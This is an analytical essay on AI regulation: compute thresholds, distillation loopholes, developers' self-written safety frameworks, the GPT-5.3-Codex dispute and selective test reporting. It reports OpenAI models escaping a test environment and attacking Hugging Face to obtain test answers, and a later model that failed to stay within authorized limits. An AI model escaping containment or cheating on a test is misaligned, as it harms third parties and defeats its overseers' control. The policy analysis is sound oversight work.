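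Their main example of narrow counting is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. The figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned. DeepSeek disclosed in its report that the figure also excluded earlier research and experiments. No legal threshold depended on the number, so the example shows how much a narrow count can omit but not that a developer evaded a rule.

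### Synthetic data, teachers and failed runs

Under the general rule in the EU guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Many developers use one model to write training data for another. If that data stays private, all the compute used to generate it counts, so a developer that generates 100 answers, trains on the best ten and discards the other 90 must count the compute for all 100. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count, since that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

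In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3×10^25 FLOP and never sells it. The developer then uses 0.1×10^25 FLOP to have the teacher generate private data and 0.8×10^25 to train a student on that data. The student's count is 0.9×10^25, below the European threshold, although the student would have been weaker without the teacher. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market.

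Pistillo and Villalobos had described this route, with what they call an "incognito" teacher, five months before the guidelines came out. They proposed either treating a student as in scope whenever its teacher is, or lowering the threshold about tenfold for distilled models. The tenfold figure is shaky because it rests partly on students being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. In one experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Lowering the European threshold by that factor would put it at 4×10^24 FLOP for students, instead of 10^24.

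California's SB 53 would deal better with a teacher model above its own compute threshold. Training such a model makes a company a frontier developer, whether or not it sells the model. If the company is also large enough, its reports to the state on internal use must cover the teacher. The law does not specify whether the teacher's compute counts towards the student, so the company might still be able to release the student without a transparency report. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, covered distilled models directly if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

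Small models are cheaper to run, so a developer that sells only distilled models may be doing so to save money.

Whether failed runs should count toward a model's training compute is a harder question. Casper and colleagues would count them, because a developer often trains several versions and keeps the best. They criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches. The Commission excludes compute spent on research that improves the model only through what people learned from the research. This rule arguably tracks danger better, because an abandoned run adds nothing else to the finished model, and a wasteful developer shouldn't look more dangerous than an efficient one with the same model. But it gives developers a reason to label as much work as possible "exploratory".

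| Compute spent on | Casper and colleagues | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Counts, unless others released it openly | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Count | Do not count if only people learned from them | Not mentioned |
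| Safety testing | Does not count | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Where SB 53 gives no rule, the developer makes the first decision. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

In Europe, a company that modifies another developer's finished model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP, a third is 3×10^25 FLOP, more than almost any customer would use. Under SB 53, a company must itself have used enough compute to exceed the threshold, so fine-tuning another company's large model would not normally bring it into scope.

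None of these rules covers the compute a model uses to answer a question. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer or try many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They propose adding the equivalent amount to the training total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as one trained with 10^26. The user pays for the extra compute on every request, which limits how much a developer would rely on it just to escape a law. The model's capability also depends partly on how customers choose to run it, which the developer cannot fully know when it adds up the compute.

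### Have developers bunched?

No regulator or researcher appears to have documented a developer shrinking a model, or recalculating its compute, to avoid being covered by an AI law. Bunching among AI developers is so far a prediction from a theoretical model.

The data could hardly show a pile-up of models just below a compute threshold anyway. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to be above 10^26, and they warned that many developers publish no compute figures. Outsiders have to estimate them from clues such as the size of a data centre. If such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 0.95×10^26 FLOP might appear anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9×10^26, so the error would hide a pile-up just below the 10^26 threshold.

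The best-known case of a developer using less compute is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training a smaller model, and would have needed more time to do the same with a larger one. The dates of the regulations also fit that explanation. California's governor did not sign SB 53 until September 2025, and President Trump had already revoked the federal order that used the same 10^26 threshold. The European threshold was in force, but it is ten times lower, so OpenAI would have needed a far smaller model to get under it.

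The EU's AI Office could run a better test. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those below the systemic-risk threshold, to document the compute used in training, though some open-source models are exempt. The office can request this documentation and could use it to see whether models cluster between, say, 0.8 and 1.0×10^25 FLOP and thin out just above. With so few models, it would still need several years of data, and it would have to check the records behind each figure.

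### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that compute is a good enough measure of danger. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that compute thresholds are likely to fail. Cohere sells its own models, so it had an interest in where regulators set the thresholds. But Pistillo and Villalobos, who want to keep the thresholds, cite the same weakness, which is that many improvements to a model add nothing to its training compute.

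The legal scholar Sandra Wachter expects developers to design models to fall below the compute threshold "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". In the notch model, a developer that cuts compute to the threshold ends up with a less capable model. Wachter's concern applies when the developer makes up for the lost compute in ways the threshold doesn't count, such as using a teacher model or longer answers.

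Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), object to making the individual model the unit of regulation. The risks a developer poses also come from how it secures its systems, what it does with unreleased models and how it runs its research. The amount of compute used to train one model reflects little of this.

The case for compute thresholds rests mostly on their use as a first filter. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) describes them as a trigger for further scrutiny, not the sole basis for deciding what rules a model should face. A first filter can tolerate errors. If it flags a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, which should show that the model is harmless.

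Compute also has practical advantages over a capability test at this stage. A developer can estimate it before training, which gives a regulator time to ask about security while the model is still being built. Cloud companies can see roughly how much computing a customer buys without seeing its code or data. And large training runs are expensive, so most universities and small companies fall below the threshold.

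Heim's claim that compute is hard to game is more open to question. He argues that a developer that cuts its compute will generally get a weaker model, whereas it could lower a benchmark score without making the model less capable. He adds that this holds for a given architecture and algorithm, and that more efficient methods reduce the compute needed over time. Distillation is one such method. His argument is therefore strong for a developer that stops training early, but much weaker for one that changes its methods.

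For a first filter, missing a model is a more serious error than wrongly including one, because no later step will catch it. This suggests setting a low compute threshold and keeping the first duty light, then using tests to decide which developers face heavier duties. The European system is closer to this than the American ones because its threshold is lower and developers can contest the result, although their full duties apply while the Commission considers their arguments.

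### Other ways of deciding who is in scope

A threshold that applies to the company avoids most of the accounting questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest attaching duties to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. A company couldn't escape these duties by splitting its compute among several models or by selling only student models. Accountants already audit company spending, though somebody would still have to decide which projects count as AI research.

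California, New York and Illinois use revenue, which is easier to verify but is a weaker indicator of danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and still escape the full duties. The test also lags behind growth, because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 stays outside the full duties until January 2028. A company just above $500 million could delay a contract by a few weeks to keep that year's revenue below the threshold. It couldn't lower its total by moving sales to a subsidiary, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together.

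In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's abilities, the size and quality of its training data, and its reach, for which the Act uses a benchmark of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation is the best answer to developers who train a student model from an undisclosed teacher model, since the Commission could assess the student's abilities directly.

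However, the Commission can use that power only if it notices the model. A designated developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so a developer that expects to be overlooked loses nothing by waiting to be designated. If the model was above the compute threshold and the developer failed to report it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can also impose a fine. The developer can ask for a designation to be reviewed after six months.

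A developer that contests its classification under the compute threshold bears the burden of proof. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to change the classification, because a model with good safeguards still has dangerous abilities, but the developer can show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That standard rises as the best models improve, so the developer of a model that was clearly in scope in 2025 might have a good case for removing it a few years later. Much of the evidence, such as benchmark results and forecasts of them, comes from the developer.

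Lawmakers can also revise the compute threshold, but they first have to decide whether it should track a given ability or the largest developers. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take 2.5×10^25 in 2027, and a threshold meant to cover that ability should fall by three-quarters. But the largest developers may be training with several times more compute by then, so the threshold should rise if it is meant to cover only them.

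The Commission can amend the European threshold without a new vote on the whole Act, but the figure remains 10^25 FLOP. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, and the legislature then has to pass them. Casper and colleagues' schedule of updates every three or six months would follow the technology more closely, but a developer planning a year-long project would not know which rules it will face at the end.

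### Local Law 144

New York City lets employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, applies to them. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is in scope if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside a CV and an interview can decide that it has no duties under the law, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

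For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, or about 5% and 3% of the employers. It is unclear why they found so few. Some employers may have used no such tool, some may have concluded in good faith that theirs was out of scope, and some may have broken the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart from the websites, so the study uses the term "null compliance" and does not accuse the other employers of violations.

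Enforcement did little to separate these cases. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city department responsible, found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Those cases are uncertain because the auditors often faced the same doubt about whether a tool was in scope, but much of the gap still seems to come from how thoroughly each side looked.

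Complaints were never likely to work well, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. People outside an AI developer know even less about how many operations went into a model. A compute threshold is at least a number, while an employer has to judge how much weight its recruiters give to a score to decide whether a rule applies.

AI regulators also have far fewer companies to check. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organizations worldwide that had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. A regulator with a threshold at 10^25 FLOP could ask every developer above a tenth of that figure for a short, signed account of its compute, including why it believes it is out of scope. The regulator could then punish false statements, which is easier than punishing silence. The lower threshold would also be a notch, but a much weaker one. If filing the account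 cost a hundredth as much as full compliance, and shrinking a model cost the same as before, the range of developers tempted to shrink their models to stay below the threshold would be a tenth as wide.

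## Being judged by a standard the developer wrote

Developers covered by AI safety laws still have considerable influence over what those laws require. Because legislators in California, New York and Illinois couldn't specify safe practice themselves, they hold each large developer to its own safety framework. The developer decides which dangers to list, where to set each capability threshold, which evaluations show that a model has reached one, and which safeguards to apply when it does. It then applies the framework to its own model and publishes the result. California's SB 53 gives the state no power to demand a stricter framework.

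### Wording, tests and timing

The wording of a promise determines which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Honesty in conversation may well matter less for a coding tool, but Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own could be harder to control.

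The developer also decides how to combine its test results. OpenAI has three cybersecurity tests, for finding software flaws, attacking a simulated network from start to finish, and doing such things consistently. It considers a model for its "High" threshold, the lower of two, only if the model passes all three, because each of the severe past attacks it studied had required all three skills. Suppose a truly dangerous model has an independent 80% chance of passing each test. Requiring all three would catch it 51% of the time, while requiring any one would catch it 99% of the time but raise more false alarms. Real tests overlap, so the gap would be smaller.

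It also matters when a developer runs its evaluations. In its framework, Google promises to run one when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its earlier evaluations still applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. No independent party has confirmed this, and Google may have finished its tests before the launch.

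Finally, SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects to break a promise with its next model can amend the promise before releasing the model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), says this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out.

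The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous.

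The wording comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the threshold, risks and safeguards for High cybersecurity in separate columns. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The risks column describes two dangers. The first is more and larger cyberattacks by people. The second is a model that bypasses OpenAI's own monitoring or containment, and only this one begins with the phrase OpenAI relied on, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

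OpenAI reads the two columns as connected. It reasons that safeguards against misalignment address the second danger, which requires autonomy, so a model without autonomy doesn't need them. The framework's general method supports this reading, because OpenAI first identifies the ways harm could occur and then picks safeguards for each.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, and another part of the framework supports that reading. There, OpenAI lists arguments it might use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. Under that approach, OpenAI would make this argument in a report on its safeguards rather than use it as a reason to skip the report.

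The second reading seems more natural. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both saw no ambiguity in the text. OpenAI's reading is still defensible, and the company may have intended it from the start. But OpenAI explained its reading in a note in the system card on the day it released the model, so no outsider could object beforehand.

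OpenAI's defence also depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither a robust test nor a set threshold for this. It relied on the judgement of its own experts and on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through the command line.

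Other results in the system card are mixed. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw it make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a benchmark that the security firm Irregular used.

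OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If it had applied the first standard of proof to both, the safeguards would probably have applied even on its own reading. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only after the fact, would have been inadequate for a report on safeguards against internal risks. So if the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it complied. The texts and the concessions are documented, but the violation is still an allegation. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and no court has ruled on the matter.

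### What the Attorney General did next

In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack is weak evidence about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

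The attack started a second argument about wording. A model can reach "Critical", OpenAI's higher threshold, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold, but Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not be severe enough to count.

California opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

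On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta appears to have announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

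Those general laws let the state argue about which safeguards were necessary, regardless of what OpenAI had promised. The weakness of this route is that the case began only after an attack on another company, the kind of attack a framework is supposed to prevent.

### The ratchet effect

In planned economies, a factory that beat its target one year got a higher target the next, so managers learned to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Safety frameworks could produce something similar, because a developer has a reason to promise less if the law makes its voluntary promises binding.

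Suppose a promise to halt development under certain conditions is worth $10 million to a developer in trust from customers and staff. There is a 20% chance that the conditions arise, and keeping the promise would then cost $100 million. If the promise is voluntary, breaking it costs $30 million in lost reputation, so the developer would break it. Making the promise is still worthwhile:

10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4

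Now suppose the law adds $40 million in fines, lawsuits and court orders for a breach. The developer would still break the promise, because $70 million is less than $100 million, but making it no longer pays:

10 − 0.2 × 70 = −4

The developer therefore drops the promise, and the public loses whatever influence the promise had on the company's behaviour. With only California's $1 million fine added, the result is 3.8, so the developer keeps making the promise. A fine that is too small to deter a breach won't discourage promises either, so any ratchet effect under SB 53 would have to come mainly from fear of larger consequences. A legislature can avoid the effect for any promise by making it compulsory.

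Two leading developers have responded to these laws by writing a second document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI followed in 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under SB 53. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

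| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy, including practices beyond legal requirements | OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and a public summary for the EU code of practice |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
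| Model that automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets | High: specific requirements on security, misuse and misalignment | Tier 2: "appropriate" safeguards |
| Model that carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: "appropriate" safeguards, and no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

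The two documents describe the cyber thresholds in nearly the same words, but only the voluntary one ties specific safeguards to them. If the newer document had been the binding one in February, the Midas Project could not have cited a requirement for misalignment safeguards. It would have had to argue that OpenAI's measures were not "appropriate", which is much harder to prove.

This comparison is probably the best evidence for a ratchet effect, because the two texts come from the same company, cover the same kinds of model, and differ mainly in their legal role. It isn't conclusive, because the legal document also covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, and has to serve several laws at once. A lawyer drafting it would avoid technical details that might soon be out of date, even if the company had no wish to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI says the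 older framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

### Two amendments and their causes

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to applying stricter safeguards or pausing if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) dropped the commitment to pause when Anthropic couldn't meet the required standard. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and made many of its plans public goals rather than "hard commitments".

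One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

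Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. The old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but a strict promise can still distort the finding that triggers it, because a developer that would be badly hurt by pausing has a strong reason to decide that its model falls just short of the threshold.

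SB 53 is not among these reasons, and it is a poor explanation for the change. Anthropic had already designated a different document as its legal framework, which largely protected the Responsible Scaling Policy from enforcement. It had also endorsed the bill, including the financial penalties for breaking a framework. But two months before releasing version 3.0, Anthropic had written that SB 53 ensured that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The law didn't prevent Anthropic from abandoning its commitment to pause, though Anthropic did publish the change and explain it at length.

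Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That makes five versions in under five months, after four in the previous two and a half years, though the count doesn't show whether the policy got weaker.

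OpenAI's best-known loosening of its own standard came earlier, in its April 2025 framework, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly, and its safeguards would have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

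That last condition prevents the simplest kind of race to the bottom. If two developers both followed it, the less protective one could never use the other as a reason to weaken its protections further. But if a third developer with no such rule released a barely protected model, both could reduce their protections to just above that model's level.

The dates again fit the ratchet effect poorly. OpenAI added the clause five months before the governor signed SB 53, although the EU AI Act had already passed. The clause looks more like a response to competition, which is also the reason OpenAI gives in the text.

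To show that regulation led a developer to write a weaker framework, a researcher would need to know what the developer would have written without the law. Competition, politics and the models all changed during the same months. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there are too few of them for a reliable result.

### Banks that measure their own risk

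Banking offers a better test, because researchers could compare the banks' own estimates with what later happened. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money so that it can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, the required amount was 8% of the loan multiplied by a risk weight. For a €100 million loan with a fixed weight of 100%, that was €8 million. Large banks could instead base the weight on their own models' estimates of the chance of default. With a weight of 50%, the bank needed only €4 million.

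German banks switched from fixed weights to their own models one group of loans at a time, as supervisors approved each model. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (a 2016 working paper, revised and published in 2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig used records of individual loans to compare those under the banks' models with those still under fixed weights. Both sets of loans went through the same financial crisis, so the crisis alone can't easily explain a difference between them.

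They found that the banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a bank predicted that 1% of its borrowers would default, 1.5% to 2% actually would. Loans made under the model-based system had higher default rates and losses, yet carried lower risk weights.

Honest modelling errors could produce low estimates, but the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk that the figures for the regulator left out. The revised version of the study reports that under-reporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. The under-reporting is well documented, but the evidence that it was deliberate is indirect.

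AI developers face weaker checks than these banks did, since no supervisor approves a safety framework before the developer uses it. They are also harder to catch, because a catastrophe caused by an AI model might never happen even if the developer's estimates were badly wrong. With banks, researchers can compare predictions with the thousands of defaults that occur in an ordinary year.

The interest-rate comparison suggests that a regulator could also compare what a developer reports about a model's abilities with what it tells customers. In the system card in which it found no evidence of long-range autonomy, OpenAI also introduces GPT-5.3-Codex as a model for "long-running tasks". Both claims can be true, because a task that takes hours may still be far simpler than a cyberattack. But a regulator could ask for the internal tests behind the sales claim.

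### Declarations against the developer's interest

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without firm evidence, which it would not have done if developers simply picked the least burdensome finding. Its conduct later in 2026 is even harder to explain that way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

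OpenAI also put all agentic use of Astra, including in training and evaluation, under monitoring that can trigger a review and interrupt dangerous activity. This goes well beyond the after-the-fact monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said stricter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays". In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

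At the earlier illustrative cost of $5.5 million per day of delay, holding back a model for three months would cost about $500 million, or 500 times California's maximum fine. The fine therefore can't have been the developer's main reason for holding the model back. Fear of another Hugging Face attack, concern for the developer's reputation and the convictions of its staff are all more plausible reasons.

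These decisions show that a developer will sometimes apply its own standard at great expense. But they came after a public disaster, when officials and journalists were watching OpenAI closely, so they are weaker evidence of how it would behave under less scrutiny. OpenAI also controlled how long any halt lasted, because its framework requires it to stop developing a Critical model only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical.

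### Making the standard harder to bend

A law could set minimum content for a framework. For each danger, it might require the developer to state a capability threshold, the tests for whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards that would follow. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards would then not be enough. This would also limit the ratchet effect, because a developer couldn't remove the required parts. The developer could still choose a lenient threshold, so minimum content makes a framework easier to enforce but not necessarily strict.

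Developers could give thirty days' notice before a weaker rule takes effect. This would stop a developer from weakening its framework the day before a launch, and would give employees and outsiders time to object. Stricter rules should take effect at once. An update that weakens some rules and tightens others, as Anthropic's version 3.0 did, is hard to classify as a whole, so the notice period would have to apply to each provision separately. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many of its updates, which makes the changes easy to find.

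The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests another rule, that a developer should be bound by the interpretation it published before the release. If it hadn't published one, the regulator would read an unclear provision against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards or clarify its framework earlier. A company could object that defendants facing a penalty are normally entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids, but that objection is weaker when the company chose the words itself. Alone, the rule would encourage developers to write clearer promises or fewer of them, so it works best alongside minimum requirements for what a framework must contain.

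The most ambitious remedy is to have someone other than the developers write the definitions. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. An equivalent body for AI could define long-range autonomy and choose a test for it, and every developer would have to use both. Dean Ball objects that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the standards. A mistake in a shared definition could also affect every developer, whereas developers with separate frameworks would make different mistakes.

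Under a compromise banking regulators agreed in 2017, a bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted lending can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the loan in the earlier example were the bank's only one, the requirement would rise from €4 million to €5.8 million. For AI, an outside body could write a short list of basic safeguards for any model that passes a common test. Developers could keep their own frameworks and update them as often as they liked, but they couldn't fall short of the list by reinterpreting or amending those frameworks.

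## Raising the test score without raising safety

None of the four AI laws requires a particular score, but test results fill many of the reports they do require. The developer usually knows the tests better than the people who read the results. It can train its model on questions similar to those in the test, run only the tests that suit it, or try many versions and report the best. When testing for dangerous abilities, it can search so briefly that it finds none. A developer can do all of this without intending to mislead.

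### The best of 27

Suppose a developer has several versions of a model, all equally safe. Each version's test score is its true level plus some luck, and the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will be

true level + m × σ

where m depends only on the number of versions.

| Versions tested | m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
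| 50 | 2.25 |

The best of 27 equally good versions therefore scores about two standard deviations above their shared level. Most of the gain comes early, and going from 27 to 50 versions adds only another quarter of a standard deviation.

Near a pass mark, this can matter a great deal. Take a test of 400 dangerous requests that a model passes if it refuses at least 98.5% of them, which means answering no more than six. A model that truly refuses 97% of such requests will answer 12 on average, and it has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 27 such versions, each on a fresh set of 400 requests, the chance that at least one passes is

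1 − (1 − 0.0435)^27 ≈ 0.70

The developer can then report a real test result that still misleads anyone who doesn't know about the other 26. The winner's chance of passing falls back to 4% if the regulator retests it on new requests.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers have tried many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, uses the votes to rate each model. This commercial ranking is not a regulatory test, and it measures how much people like a model's answers rather than its safety.

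In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models on Chatbot Arena. They also sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that handle images. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

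To see how much a developer could gain from repeated testing, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, and the best of 27 copies would score about 22 points above the average copy. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

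Several members of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as they disclose.

The operator, LMArena, disputes how much this matters. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points. Using the multipliers in the table, the gain for 27 versions would be about 10 points. An 11-point lead on the Elo scale means winning 51.6% of contests. The effect of luck also shrinks after a model's release, because the site keeps collecting votes and four times as many votes halve the error.

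LMArena also rejects the study's simulation, which put the gain far higher. The study reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator's side, objects that the simulation's result depends on an assumed spread of scores and confuses luck with real differences between versions. If one version really is better, part of a ranking's purpose is to help the developer find it.

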